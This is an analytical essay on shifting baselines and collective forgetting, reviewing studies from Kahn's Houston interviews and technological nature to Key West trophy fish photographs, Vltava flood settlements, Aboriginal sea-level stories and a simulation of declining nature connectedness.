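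Kahn and his colleagues later interviewed 14-year-olds in a city and in a remote part of the Brazilian Amazon, and young people aged 10 to 19 in Lisbon. One of the 42 questions in Lisbon was whether it would be all right for everyone to throw their garbage in the river. According to the University of Washington, Kahn found similar beliefs about nature in these places. Across the studies, only about 4% of the children gave reasons based on nature's own moral standing.

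Children in very different places objected to pollution, mostly for the sake of people. This is evidence about moral reasoning, not evidence that each generation has a lower baseline than the last. The similarity of their answers is slightly awkward for Kahn, because a child in the rainforest and a child beside an oil refinery build their ideas from very different surroundings. He could reply that children everywhere share the moral rule against polluting and differ only in what they count as polluted, but he would need to measure that difference.

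### Whether the children had simply not been told

A nine-year-old may know what air pollution is from school or television without realising that the smell outside her window is an example of it. Kahn has acknowledged he cannot rule this out. Kahn and Friedman also found that developmental factors limited the children's awareness of environmental problems, as one would expect if children learn such facts as they grow older.

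Most of the children could identify other cities that were polluted, according to the University of Washington's *What counts as nature* (2017). They had therefore connected pollution to real places, though not to their own, which counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation, that pollution was only a word from a lesson. But this is also a problem for Kahn's account. The children had presumably heard about those cities from adults or television, so they could judge a city polluted without having lived somewhere cleaner. Perhaps nobody had told them that Houston was polluted too.

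Kahn and Friedman also interviewed 24 Black parents in Houston. The parents knew about the harm done by air and water pollution and garbage, and said they talked to their children about such problems. If the children learned what their parents knew as they grew up, no knowledge would have been lost between generations.

People may also stop noticing a constant smell. Evans, Jacobs and Frager found in 1982 that long-term residents of Los Angeles thought the smog was less harmful to their health than recent arrivals did. Adults may therefore get used to pollution regardless of where they grew up.

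A better test would compare children born in Houston with children of the same age who had moved there from a cleaner town. If Kahn is right, the newcomers should be much more likely to call Houston polluted. Giving both groups a lesson on the city's air would then test the rival explanation, that the children born there only lacked information. If that explanation is right, the lesson should close most of the gap.

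Kahn might not consider that result decisive. He told the University of Washington that people at some point understand that their baseline is wrong, but not "at a visceral level". If so, a person could answer every question about Houston's air correctly and still have environmental generational amnesia. This makes the theory harder to refute. It also weakens the Houston interviews as evidence for it, because they tested what the children knew about their city, not what felt normal to them.

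Children do notice environmental damage in some places. In *Through the Eyes of Children*, Indonesian children drew their surroundings and explained the drawings. They showed a strong awareness of damage to forests and rivers and of its causes. One possible reason for the contrast with Houston is the speed of the damage. A child who watches loggers clear a forest within a few years can compare the land before and after, but she can't do that with a refinery built before she was born. If this is right, Kahn's theory applies best to losses that take much longer than a childhood.

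### A window, a screen and a blank wall

Kahn's later experiments were about what he calls technological nature, which is technology that shows, imitates or adds to the natural world. In *A Plasma Display Window*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2008) tested whether a live picture of nature calms people as well as the real view. They put 90 students, one at a time, in the same university office. Thirty sat facing a glass window with a view of nature, 30 faced a plasma screen showing almost the same view live in high definition, and 30 faced a blank wall.

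According to the Center for Health Design (2015), each student waited for five minutes, did four tasks, such as proofreading and thinking of unusual uses for a tin can, and then waited another five minutes. Before each of the six activities, a researcher gave instructions, which raised the student's heart rate a little and served as the mild stress. The researchers measured how fast the heart rate fell during the first minute of each activity. A camera recorded when the student looked at the window, screen or wall.

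Heart rates fell faster with the glass window than with the blank wall, but no faster with the screen than with the wall. Students looked at the screen as often as at the window, but spent longer looking at the window. The longer they looked through the window, the faster their heart rates tended to fall, while time spent looking at the screen made no significant difference.

The comparison was not fully random because the screen was hard to install and remove, so the researchers ran all the screen sessions in the first five weeks and all the window sessions in the next five. They ran half of the blank-wall sessions in each period, which gives some protection against a difference between the two groups of students. Only the glass window let in daylight, which may itself help people recover, although variation in the amount of light from the window had no significant effect. With 30 people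 in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the screen.

The researchers thought the screen probably failed because people knew the view was not real, according to the British Psychological Society. It could also have failed because nearby branches on a flat screen do not shift against the background when a viewer moves her head, as they do through a window. A virtual-reality headset can reproduce that shift, so the plasma-screen result may not hold for newer equipment. Kahn expects technological nature to "always" be a diminished experience compared with the real thing, which is a much broader claim than this experiment can support.

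For *Office Window of the Future*, Friedman, Kahn and their colleagues equipped seven windowless university offices with large screens showing the scene outside. Over 16 weeks they collected 652 pages of interviews, journal entries and emails. The staff reported feeling better, thinking better and being more connected to nature and to the people around them. Their main worry was the privacy of passers-by whom the camera filmed.

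### Children and robot dogs

In *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs*, Melson, Kahn and colleagues compared how 72 children aged 7 to 15 treated a live Australian Shepherd and AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony. They watched the children with both dogs and asked them what each was like. The table shows how often the children agreed with three kinds of statement.

| What the children agreed that the dog had or could be | Live dog | Robot dog |
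|---|---|---|
| Mental states, such as feelings | 83.6% | 56.2% |
| A companion | 91.4% | 70.0% |
| Moral standing | 86.3% | 75.7% |

The children answered more positively about the live dog each time, but most of their answers about the robot were also positive. Nearly half of the children petted the robot gently at least once, the British Psychological Society reports, and they were no more likely to approve of hitting it than of hitting the live dog. Older children tended to see the robot as less real.

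Some of this may be pretend play. Kahn and colleagues had earlier given 80 children between about three and six years old both AIBO and a stuffed dog. The children reasoned about the two in similar ways, but they did not treat the robot as just another toy. They tried more often to get a response from it and were more often wary of it, whereas they made the stuffed dog move and act, and more often treated it roughly. Barber, Somogyi and colleagues (2023) have since compared a live dog, a lifelike robot and a toy dog in *Exploring the role of aliveness in children's responses to a dog*, which makes it easier to separate children's response to a living animal from their response to a moving machine.

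The experiments with AIBO show that children readily treat a robot as something like a pet. The researchers did not follow children who grew up with only the robot or only a dog, so the experiments do not establish what a child misses by having the robot instead.

### How a substitute can hide a loss

Kahn studied screens, robot pets and a garden that people tended over the internet, and concluded that technological nature is better than nothing but not as good as real nature. He worries that a substitute good enough to stop people complaining, such as a screen in a windowless office, also removes the pressure to give them real nature.

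Suppose a company bricks up its office windows. The staff will probably complain if it leaves the walls blank, but many may be content if it replaces the windows with screens showing a live view of the weather and the people outside. They may recover from stress more slowly than before, but few would notice, and fewer still would trace it to the missing windows. Twenty years later, most of the staff have only ever worked with screens, and they feel lucky when they compare their rooms with the blank corridor.

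The first staff remember the windows well, but they don't report what they still lack because it is too slight or too hard to identify. The baseline shifts later, when people who never had windows replace the first staff and find no record of a complaint. So a substitute can start the process without anyone's memory failing.

The two screen studies fit the first part of this story. Office staff said a screen improved their well-being, while students' heart rates showed no measurable benefit from a screen compared with a blank wall. But the studies involved different people and measured different things. The office staff had no window before they got a screen, so they were reacting to a gain. To test whether a screen keeps people from noticing a loss, researchers would have to take windows away from two groups of office workers, give only one group screens, and compare each group's complaints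 with its health.

Kahn argues that people can adapt to a place without flourishing in it. He told Venkatesh that an elephant can survive in a zoo enclosure the size of a parking lot. If he is right, people could be content with the screen and still be missing something valuable. The heart-rate results give a modest reason to doubt that contentment reliably measures well-being, but they cover only a few minutes of mild stress.

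Technological nature can also raise people's baseline. A young diver could learn from a 1960 film of a reef that fish used to be far more plentiful there, while a live feed would show only what is left. Whether technological nature lowers the baseline may therefore depend on whether it shows the past or the present.

The same problem could arise when an AI's objective leaves out a good, including when an AI system is itself the substitute for that good. Complaints are one of the main ways developers could learn that something is missing. A system that supplies most of what people want from the good could reduce complaints long before it replaced everything that made the good worth having.

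### What Kahn's 2026 restatement adds

In his 2026 commentary, Kahn calls the research on environmental generational amnesia "still modest" but says its findings are consistent across environments and cultures. The commentary draws on a review of existing studies and on his argument from Piaget, not on a new experiment. He also extends his criticism of Pauly to "landscape amnesia", a term the geographer Jared Diamond used in 2005.

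The surveys of older and younger adults mostly fit Kahn's theory, but they cannot show that childhood experience sets the baseline. A young fisher's low baseline could come from what he saw at six or in his first year on the boats, and his answers would be the same either way. To separate the two, a researcher could compare fishers who started work in the same year in the same port, some of whom grew up beside rich waters and others beside depleted ones. If Kahn is right, the two groups' baselines should still differ after both have studied the same catch records.

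Kahn doubts that information is enough, so he recommends giving children more direct experience of nature, the wilder the better, as a key solution to environmental generational amnesia. He and his colleagues watched children at a forest preschool in Seattle and described eight ways they interacted with nature, such as climbing small trees, imitating animals and waiting attentively. These observations do not show whether the children developed a higher standard for what a healthy forest is.

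## Written records and the speed of collective forgetting

A survey can go back only as far as its oldest respondent remembers, but documents, photographs and physical remains can go back much further. Large, deep reefs of pearl oysters once grew in the Gulf of California, for example, but they had disappeared by 1940, and biologists know of them only from old documents.

In *The value of evidence about past abundance*, Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues gathered descriptions of the Gulf by conquerors, pirates, missionaries and naturalists who visited between the 16th and 19th centuries. In 1540 a Spanish crew near Cabo San Lucas met more than 500 whales within an hour, in two or three groups. Today the largest groups are of sperm whales and rarely include more than 12 adult females with their young. In 1539 the explorer Francisco de Ulloa thought it would be no exaggeration to put the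 number of sea lions in a single bay at "a hundred thousands". In the early 2000s the whole Gulf had about 31,000, even though the population had at least quadrupled since the 1970s.

Ulloa did not count the sea lions, and he may have wanted to impress Hernán Cortés, who had sent him. Experienced sailors could also be wrong about what they saw. James Colnett, who explored the area for the English whaling industry in the 1790s, met a whaler who boasted of the sperm whales he had seen off California. When a group of pilot whales appeared, the man insisted that they were sperm whales. The accounts are more convincing when the writer would have suffered from a mistake. Pirate captains reported taking about 100 nesting turtles in a night, and they had to feed their crews on those turtles for weeks.

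Old accounts can also correct official statistics. Official landings of Gulf grouper appeared to rise, while travellers' accounts and fishers' histories pointed to a collapse. Landings measure only what boats bring ashore, so they can rise while the stock falls if more boats go out or crews travel further.

### Trophy photographs and ear bones

Charter boats in Key West, Florida, hang the day's largest fish on a board at the dock, where passengers pose with them. A professional photographer took pictures of these displays from 1956 to 1985. In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan compared those pictures with ones she took in 2007 of fish from the same two companies' boats. She worked out each fish's length from the height of the board, which had not changed, and estimated its weight from its length, using the usual ratio for its species.

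Across 1,275 fish, the average weight fell 88%, from 19.9 kg in the late 1950s to 2.3 kg in 2007, mostly because the species on the boards had changed. In the late 1950s, large groupers, averaging 135 cm, made up two-thirds of the weight. By 2007, 72% of the trophies were snappers, most of them under 40 cm long. In the early pictures, fish of that size often lay in a pile under the board.

Fishing bans that began in 1990 for the goliath grouper and 1997 for the Nassau grouper explain part of the change. But McClenachan still found a significant fall in average size after leaving out the protected species. The number of goliath groupers on display per trip had already fallen by 86% before 1979, more than a decade before the ban.

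In 2007 dollars, the price of a trip stayed between $40 and $48 a day for the whole half-century, and the number of passengers per trip held steady from 1982 to 2006. McClenachan considers this a shifted baseline among anglers, who pay as much as ever for much smaller fish. That may be true, but nobody asked the passengers what they expected to catch, and a tourist could know that the fish were bigger in 1957 and still enjoy a day at sea.

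Physical remains can reveal changes that nobody wrote down. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* (Lilkendey, Hegg and colleagues, 2025) examines the ear bones of New Zealand snapper, which grow a little every day and take up chemicals from the water. Barium is more concentrated in estuaries than in the open sea, so a high level near the centre of the bone suggests that the fish spent its early life in an estuary. The researchers ran a laser from the centre of each bone to its edge, measured the elements along the line, and used a computer to sort the fish into two groups by the similarity of their profiles.

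| Date of the fish | Source | Ear bones | Share in the group with high early barium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th century | Māori refuse heaps | 15 | 80% |
| 15th century | Māori refuse heaps | 43 | 95% |
| 17th–18th century | Māori refuse heap | 5 | 100% |
| 1975 | Commercial catch | 20 | 50% |
| 2016–2020 | Recreational catch | 130 | 30% |

Lilkendey and colleagues conclude that soil washed off cleared land made the estuaries murky and drove young snapper out. The general direction is clear, but the two groups overlap heavily, scoring only 0.05 on a scale where values near 0 mean overlap and 1 means complete separation. The researchers also describe a "near-total avoidance" of estuaries by modern snapper, which is hard to reconcile with the 30% that still have the old profile. They date the change to New Zealand's industrialisation in the 19th century, but they had no bones from between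 the 18th century and 1975. The study provides evidence of where young snapper lived, but does not establish whether they became fewer or smaller.

Researchers can use diaries, photographs and ear bones to prove that something was lost, but to prove that people have forgotten it, they must also find out what people now believe. Jeremy Jackson, McClenachan's adviser, said in an article by Aguilera (2009) for the Scripps Institution of Oceanography that fishery managers wrongly assume the Florida Keys were pristine in the 1980s. Commercial fishers had been catching large groupers there since at least the 1880s and had reduced the sharks by the 1940s, so even the earliest photographs show a depleted reef. But Jackson was giving his impression of the managers' beliefs and cited no survey. The Yangtze study is better evidence of forgetting because its researchers asked the fishers what they knew.

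### How quickly odd weather stops seeming odd

The claim that people would forget a lost good "within a few generations" also depends on how fast they forget. The fastest rate comes from Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from 12.8 million people in the mainland United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and used keywords to find the ones about weather.

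They compared each county's temperature in each week with its average for that week of the year in 1981–1990. They then tested whether people posted less about unusual temperatures where similar ones had been common over the previous 15 years. Their model controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

People posted more about the weather when a cold week was colder than it used to be, or when a hot, humid week was hotter. But if a county had had the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, it no longer drew extra comment. Interest in unusual heat seemed to fade even faster, though that estimate was less precise. The results fit a baseline made up of the weather from two to eight years earlier:

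baseline this year = w₂ × (temperature 2 years ago) + … + w₈ × (temperature 8 years ago)

Moore and colleagues treat people's baseline as a weighted average of past temperatures, in which those from two to four years ago count most. Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C every year and its residents' baseline is, on average, the temperature of four years ago. Each year will seem only 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after 60 years, when the town is 3°C warmer than at the start. When Moore and colleagues applied their baseline to high-emissions climate projections, about a quarter of the years in this century were cooler than people would expect.

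The researchers also tested whether people had stopped remarking on the temperatures because they no longer minded them. They scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme cold and humid heat made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. This is good evidence that people can stop noticing a condition that still harms them, at least as far as mood can be judged from word choice.

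The five-year figure is based on what people post, so it does not strictly measure forgetting. People tend to post about what surprises them, and someone in Minnesota may stop posting about mild winters while still clearly remembering the cold ones of her childhood. The researchers also followed counties rather than individuals. They warn that storms, floods and fires may stay remarkable for longer than average temperatures.

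### From conversation to the record

Citations, plays and page views measure attention more directly. Physics papers and patents gain fewer citations as they age, even among those that started with the same number. The drop is steep at first, then gradual. Online plays and page views follow the same pattern for films, songs that reached the American charts, and biographies of successful athletes.

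A simple model reproduces the curve. It assumes that people give a work attention either because others are talking about it, u, or because they come across it in a record such as a book or database, v. Conversation fades at a rate p and also turns into records at a rate r, while attention from records fades at a much slower rate q:

du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv

If all the attention starts out as conversation, N, then the total after t years is

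S(t) = N[(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + re^(−qt)] / (p + r − q)

For example, if p = 0.25, r = 0.10 and q = 0.005 a year, attention falls to about 30% of its starting level in ten years, but takes another forty to fall to about 23%, because by then nearly all of it comes from records. In the actual data, the fast phase lasts about 5.6 years for songs and 20 to 30 years for athletes' biographies.

The data on papers and patents follow the same works through time. The data on songs, films and athletes compare older and newer examples in a single period, so they have the same weakness as a single survey of old and young people. Songs from the 1960s may get fewer plays now because of their age or because they were never as popular. The model's fit to the curve also doesn't prove that conversation and records produce it. The data measure attention, so a song that nobody plays any more counts as fading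 even if everyone over 60 could still sing it.

If the model is right, keeping a record slows the loss of attention but does not prevent it. Even a complete record, if nobody reads it, preserves evidence of a lost good but does not stop people's baselines from shifting.

### Caution after floods on the Vltava

Where people settle after a flood can show how long they remember it. In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) examined where people in what is now the Czech Republic founded towns and villages before and after seven great floods on the Vltava between 1118 and 1845. Most of the floods carried more than 4,000 cubic metres of water a second through Prague, where the usual flow is about 145. One was part of a series in 1342 and 1343 that destroyed Prague's stone bridge, which had stood since 1172 (*Cascading continental-scale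 floods across Europe in 1342–1343*).

Fanta and colleagues measured how high each of 1,293 new settlements stood above the nearest river or stream. They grouped the settlements by whether they were founded in the 25 years before a flood, the first 25 years after it, or the next 25. People built on higher ground in the first generation after a flood, but by the second they were building about as low as before. A larger set of settlements, covering four generations, showed no further change. The researchers conclude that caution depended on people who had seen a flood and faded once those people were gone.

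The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The researchers had meant to use settlements outside the Vltava basin as a comparison group, but those settlements moved uphill even more after the floods. They explain that the same floods struck much of Central Europe. That is likely for floods as large as those of the 1340s, but it leaves the study with no unflooded region for comparison. In the valleys with mapped flood zones, which held 252 settlements, the share built inside the zone did not change significantly after floods.

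The founders may also have remembered the danger and accepted it. They needed water every day, whereas a great flood came once in several generations, and safe land became scarcer as the population grew. Within the Vltava basin, settlements founded after later floods stood higher than those founded after earlier ones, which is some evidence of learning over a longer period, though Fanta and colleagues suggest that it may only reflect a later move into the hills.

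The study is therefore fairly good evidence that extra caution lasted about 25 years. It is much weaker evidence for the claim that knowledge passed down through the generations is "a myth", since the researchers had no record of what the founders knew. A villager in 1710 might have told his children about the flood of 1655 and still built his house by the stream.

### Stories of a rising sea

The main evidence for very slow forgetting comes from Australia. The sea there rose as the ice sheets melted and reached roughly its present level about 7,000 years ago. Nunn and Reid (2015), in *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast*, collected stories from 21 places around the coast about the sea covering land where people had lived.

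One story explains how Kangaroo Island was cut off from mainland South Australia. An ancestral figure named Ngurunduri chased his two wives along the coast until he saw them crossing to the island on a strip of land, or in some versions a line of boulders. In his anger he made the sea rise and drown them, and the water never receded. The wives and their belongings became the small islands now called The Pages.

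To date such a story, Nunn and Reid work out how much lower the sea must have been for its details to be true, then look up when the sea was last at that level. People could have crossed to Kangaroo Island without boats when the sea was about 32 or 33 metres lower, which was last the case about 10,000 years ago. Across the 21 places, the method gives ages from 7,250 to 13,070 years. Scholars have generally thought that memories of particular people and events survive by word of mouth for no more than 500 to 800 years, because storytellers keep adding material that eventually obscures the original.

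Nunn and Reid think such memories last longest where a society is isolated, where survival depends on traditional knowledge, and where stories are tied to places people can still see. Aboriginal societies met all these conditions, and they taught knowledge of the land systematically through stories, songs, dances and ritual. Stone Pages' *Indigenous Australian storytelling records sea level rises 7,000 years ago* (2016) quotes Reid on "cross-generational cross-checking". He describes a father teaching his son the stories of their country, while the son's nephews and nieces have a duty to make sure he knows them properly. Three generations therefore hear the same version, and a mistake survives only if all of them miss it.

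### Doubts about the dates

The dating method assumes that the details of a story come from people who saw the flooding, which is what a sceptic would most want to see proved. The depth of the water gives the story's age only if that assumption holds. Somebody could instead have made up the story 600 years ago, since a person looking at an island across a narrow strait could easily guess that the two shores were once joined. Nunn and Reid answer that people all around the continent told much the same story, often in several independent versions. But those people also looked out at islands and shallow bays, so they could have made the same guess independently.

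Details that nobody could guess from the shore would be better evidence. The Narrangga people of South Australia said that Spencer Gulf was once a valley with a line of freshwater lagoons, each with its own kinds of water bird, and emus in the open country between them. If sea-floor surveys found old lagoons where the Narrangga described them, guesswork would be a much less likely explanation.

The date of the same story depends heavily on how it is interpreted. If the sea first broke in at the mouth of the gulf, sea level may have been 50 metres lower than today. If the story refers to a narrower part further north, it need only have been 22 metres lower. The sea rose about 120 metres between 18,000 and 7,000 years ago, or roughly a metre a century, so the two readings are more than 2,000 years apart.

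Sediment seems to have blocked the entrance to Port Phillip Bay, beside Melbourne, and let the bay dry out between 2,800 and 1,000 years ago, after which the sea broke back in. Nunn and Reid accept that most of the stories about kangaroo hunting on the floor of the bay may refer to this period. If so, the stories may be only about 1,000 years old, which is still older than the usual limit.

Settlers and other Europeans wrote down First Nations Australians' oral stories after 1788, and some of them may have asked leading questions or misunderstood the answers. Science may also have influenced later versions. Nunn and Reid (2023), in *Evidence that the Oral Stories of First Nations Australians*, quote Dick Roughsey, a Lardil man who finished his autobiography in 1970. He wrote that his home islands had once been part of a peninsula and mentioned geologists' views in the same passage. The tradition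 may be much older than his book, but his version is not independent of the scientific account.

The surviving versions of the Ngurunduri story probably combine events from several people's lives, perhaps from very different periods. A story can get the people and the order of events wrong and still preserve the fact that there was once land where there is now sea, so some historians go too far when they argue that such mixing makes the stories useless as records of fact. It is plausible that at least some of these memories have lasted more than 7,000 years, but the individual dates are much less certain than the precise figures suggest.

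### Why some forgetting is fast and some slow

| What people forgot or remembered | What researchers measured | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual temperatures, in Moore and colleagues | How much people posted about the weather | About 5 years |
| Songs and athletes | The fast phase of declining attention | About 6 years for songs, 20–30 for athletes |
| Great floods, in Fanta and colleagues | How high people built new settlements | About 25 years |
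| People and events in most oral traditions | Whether the core of the story survived | 500–800 years at most, on the usual view |
| Land lost to the sea, in Nunn and Reid | Whether the story survived | 7,250–13,070 years if the dating is right; perhaps about 1,000 for Port Phillip Bay |

These timescales can't be compared directly, because the researchers measured different things. Surprise can fade long before knowledge does, and people can know about a danger and still ignore it. The Czech villages' memory of floods might have seemed to last for centuries if researchers had checked whether anyone still told stories about them, while Aboriginal groups' memory might have seemed much shorter if judged by where they camped.

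The difference in sampling also exaggerates the contrast. Fanta and colleagues included settlements whether or not their founders seemed to remember a flood. Nunn and Reid could include only stories that survived, and nobody knows how many other drowned places people have forgotten. Their work can therefore show that very long memory is possible, but not how common it is.

Even so, the difference between 25 years and several thousand is probably too large to come only from the choice of measure. Written records do not explain it, since chroniclers wrote about the Vltava floods and the Aboriginal storytellers had no writing. Repetition is a better explanation. Fanta and colleagues suggest that a community needs a reminder about once in each generation. The great floods they studied on the Vltava came 61 to 224 years apart. In Aboriginal Australia the flooding never happened again, but teaching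 provided the reminder, and certain relatives had a duty to check that the teaching was accurate.

The evidence therefore makes it reasonable to expect forgetting "within a few generations" when nobody has the job of passing the knowledge on, but it does not support this as a rule for all societies. Researchers could test the role of repetition by comparing where new houses are allowed in towns that hold a yearly ceremony at their high-water mark and in similar towns that do not.

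A slow loss may also be harder to pass on than a sudden one. Sea level rose by about a metre a century, and much of that rise would have been hard to notice from year to year, though it could flood some low-lying places quickly. Yet in the stories the sea usually arrives all at once, after a quarrel or a crime. This may be accurate for some places, but it may also be how storytellers made a gradual change memorable. The passengers at Key West had no such event to talk about, because the fish on the boards shrank gradually.

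## Falling contact with nature and models of how it passes between generations

Older people are more likely to keep telling younger ones about a lost good if they still care about it. That caring can fade through what Pyle called the extinction of experience, the progressive loss of direct contact with nature. Soga and Gaston (2016), in *Extinction of experience*, trace this to a loss of opportunity and a loss of orientation. People lose opportunity when they move to a city or the local plants and animals die out, leaving less nature within reach. A loss of orientation means they feel less drawn to the nature that remains.

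In a survey of more than 1,000 schoolchildren in China, children in the countryside visited natural places more often than children in city centres and did more kinds of things there, which shows the effect of opportunity. In Brisbane, Australia, how often people used the city's green spaces depended more on orientation (how attached they felt to nature) than on opportunity (how much green space their neighbourhood had).

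The loss of nearby nature and the loss of interest in it reinforce each other, much as in Pyle's cycle. If a town builds over its last meadow, residents lose interest in wild plants and animals and visit the woods outside town less often. They also become less willing to donate to protect the woods or vote for a candidate who would protect them, so fewer people object when a developer applies to build there.

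Soga and Gaston describe two ways this cycle reaches the next generation. Children pick up attitudes to nature from parents, friends and teachers, so adults who have lost interest in nature raise children who are less interested in it. Shifting baselines also lower the standard the public will accept.

Most of the evidence for these steps is correlational. In a survey of over 1,000 Americans, for example, those who had hiked, played in the woods or planted seeds as children had more favourable attitudes to the environment as adults. But parents who take their children to the woods probably also teach them to value woods, and a survey of adults cannot easily separate the effect of that teaching from the effect of time spent in the woods.

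Even people who work outdoors may be losing contact with nature. Soga and Gaston (2026), in *Reconnecting People to Nature Across Society to Shape the Future of Biodiversity*, point out that many farmers now drive tractors with soundproofed, air-conditioned cabs, and that sensors and automated machines can reduce the time they spend looking at their crops and soil. The effect on how they manage their land is still unknown.

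### Where contact has fallen and where it has not

Researchers have tracked trends in contact with nature in few places. Cazalis, Loreau and Barragan-Jason (2023), in *A global synthesis of trends in human experience of nature*, went through 1,457 papers and found only 18 that measured a trend, either in people's direct contact with nature or in its presence in books, films and other cultural products. North America, Western Europe and Japan accounted for 61% of the studies. Eleven of the 18 measured direct contact, and the table gives some of their results.

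| Place | What researchers tracked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Visits to national parks | Down by a quarter in 24 years |
| Japan | Children's experience of local flowering plants | Less frequent and less varied |
| Singapore | Use of green spaces | No significant trend |
| Germany and the Czech Republic | 31 measures of children's experience of nature, over 120 years | 16 rose, 9 fell, 6 showed no clear trend |
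| 280 protected areas worldwide | Visits | Mixed, with increases in Africa, Asia and Latin America |

In the German and Czech study, fewer children had seen a skylark than in the past, but more had seen a hedgehog. Cazalis and colleagues pooled the studies of direct contact and estimated a decline that they could not distinguish from no change. This is weak evidence that contact has held steady, because with so few studies they could easily have missed a real decline.

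Visits to parks are also an imperfect measure of contact. Cazalis and colleagues suggest that people in some rich countries may now travel abroad to see nature, which would lower visit counts at home and raise them in Africa or Latin America. Visit counts also exclude what people do in their gardens. Cox and Gaston (2018) report in *Human–nature interactions and the consequences and drivers of provisioning wildlife* that about 48% of households in the UK and 73% in the United States put out food for birds. They suggest that people may do this partly to make up for contact lost elsewhere.

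Most of the world has no trend data on contact with nature, so Cazalis and colleagues looked at opportunities for contact instead. In 2020 the average person lived 9.7 km from the nearest area with little human impact, 7% further than in 2000. The share of people living in towns and cities rose from 34% in 1960 to 56% in 2019. Since 2000, tree cover in cities has fallen in 125 of the 133 countries that had a reasonable amount to begin with. These figures make it likely that contact is falling in the growing cities of Africa, Asia and South America, but they do not measure contact itself, since people who live near nature may not visit it.

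Opportunities for everyday contact with nature have shrunk in most countries, and some kinds of contact have fallen in some rich ones. The evidence does not establish the "ongoing global decline" in contact that Soga and Gaston still described in 2026.

The decline is clearer in cultural products. Natural settings and animals became less common in American children's picture books between 1938 and 2008, as did natural settings in Disney and Pixar films between 1937 and 2010. Nature-related words have become rarer in English-language fiction, song lyrics and film storylines since 1950. Cazalis and colleagues pooled the studies of this kind and found a significant fall.

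### A simulation of 1800 to 2020

There are no surveys of people's connection to nature from 1800, so the psychologist Miles Richardson used the frequency of nature words in books as a substitute. In *Modelling Nature Connectedness Within Environmental Systems* (2025), he tried to reproduce the decline in these words with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules. Each simulated person has a nature connectedness score from 0 to 100, which represents how close they feel to the natural world. Psychologists often measure this in real people by showing them pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees and asking which pair best matches their relationship with nature.

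The simulation starts in 1800 with 100 families on a grid of 1,600 squares, about 87% of them nature. Each year the program turns some nature squares into urban ones, following the rise in the share of Americans living in towns and cities from 7.3% in 1810 to 82.7% in 2020. From 1970 it also turns some squares into "degraded" land to represent the loss of wildlife. Each family has up to two children, born when their parents are between 18 and 25, and people live to about 65. Grown children settle on urban squares near their parents.

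A person's connectedness at birth depends on the parents' average score and on how many of the eight surrounding squares are nature. Each year after that, it rises a little if the person has enough nature nearby and pays attention to it, and otherwise it falls a little. People who already feel close to nature pay more attention, so they gain more from the same surroundings.

For the target, Richardson chose 28 general words, such as *river*, *meadow*, *blossom*, *moss* and *beak*, and looked up how often they appeared in English-language books each year. He left out species names because their use might reflect people's knowledge or the state of wildlife. The frequency of the 28 words fell 60.6% between 1800 and 1990, then partly recovered, and by 2020 it was 52.4% below the 1800 level.

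Richardson ran the simulation with many combinations of settings and kept the one whose connectedness scores came closest to the word counts. In that version, connectedness fell by 61.5%, and a child's starting score was calculated with a weight of 0.80 for the parents and 0.20 for the surroundings. He then removed the yearly changes, so that people kept the score they were born with, and tuned the settings again. The fit was almost as good, with an average error of 0.0459 compared with 0.0440. Richardson concluded that what parents pass on matters far more to the long decline than what happens to people during their lives.

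In the simulation, a population can lose most of its attachment to nature even if no one loses any during their lifetime, because each generation can start lower than the last. Kahn and Pauly described the same pattern, but they were writing about what people think is normal, while Richardson is modelling how close people feel to nature. A person can feel distant from nature and still know that there used to be more of it.

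Richardson's claim that parents are the "dominant driver" of the decline is less certain. In the simulation, the decline begins because towns replace nature around newborn children. Parents then pass the loss on, but they also slow it, because they grew up with more nature than their children. When Richardson reduced the parents' weight from 0.80 to 0.50, connectedness fell by more than 80% instead of about 60%. His comparison shows that experience after birth adds little to the fit, but it does not show that parents matter more than surroundings, because he did not report a version in which parents had no influence.

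### What a match with book words can show

Richardson calls the match between his simulation and the word counts "remarkable" and treats it as support for the model's assumptions, but he chose the settings to produce that match. He could adjust five settings to reproduce one fairly smooth decline, and quite different models could probably have done the same. A harder test would be to tune the settings on the years up to 1900 and see whether the simulation predicted the next 120 years.

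The use of nature words fell steadily until it began to recover after 1990, a change the simulation did not reproduce. Richardson suggests several possible reasons for the recovery, including a growing interest in spirituality, greater environmental awareness, a fashion for nature writing and a fault in the recent word data. If a fashion in publishing can raise the count without people feeling closer to nature, other fashions may have lowered it over the previous two centuries.

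Some of the 28 words have other meanings, as in the *branches* of a bank, a visitor who *leaves*, or the *nature* of a contract. The mix of books also changes over time. If engineering manuals make up a larger share, the word *meadow* will become less frequent even if people love meadows as much as before. Richardson found a correlation of 0.96 between the words' frequency in books and their frequency in the record of debates in the British Parliament. This makes an error peculiar to the book collection less likely, but two series that both fall for 200 years will correlate strongly whatever the cause. A changing mix of texts is less of a concern in the studies of fiction and song lyrics, because each compares texts of the same kind.

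The cause of the decline is also in dispute. Richardson's simulation uses the growth of towns and the loss of nature. However, *Country-level factors in a failing relationship with nature* (Richardson, Hamlin and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of twentieth-century popular culture by Selin and Pelin Kesebir, which found that new technologies explained the decline in nature words better than urbanisation did. If people turned from the garden to the television, their orientation towards nature may have declined before their opportunity to experience it did. A model driven only by changes in the landscape would then have the wrong cause, even if it fitted the data well.

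Evidence from outside the books is limited. Richardson notes that in a survey of 63 countries, the gap between Americans and people in Nepal, the highest-scoring country, was 57.5% of the full range. He takes this as a sign that a fall of about 60% is plausible. But present-day Nepal doesn't show how Americans felt in 1800, and the two countries differ in many ways besides urbanisation.

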